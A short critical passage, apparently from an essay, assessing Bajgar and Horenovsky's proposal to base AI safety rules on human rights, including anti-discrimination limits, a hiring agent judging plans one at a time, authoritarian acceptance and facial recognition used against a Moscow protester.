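Freedom from discrimination only partly fits this proposal. Prabhakaran and colleagues class it as a negative right, but Bajgar and Horenovsky would start with the most widely supported rights. American officials' retreat from disparate impact shows how contested indirect discrimination is. The method also evaluates one plan at a time, so a hiring agent could miss a pattern across thousands of rejections unless it treated its whole hiring policy as a single plan.

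Work on present bias could still help with later systems, because both tasks require ways to turn a legal norm into something a model can learn and to check that the model has learned it. Bajgar and Horenovsky hope people who disagree about which risks matter most can support the same rules for different reasons. But nobody has shown that a model trained not to discriminate would also be safer in other respects. Bajgar and Horenovsky also expect that narrower methods will long remain better for problems such as gender bias.

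They also expect authoritarian governments to accept the plan, since no government wants dangerous machines violating rights in its streets. That may be true of machines the government doesn't control. But the proposal sets aside military and security uses, and when Moscow police used facial recognition to find a peaceful protester, the system worked as they intended.
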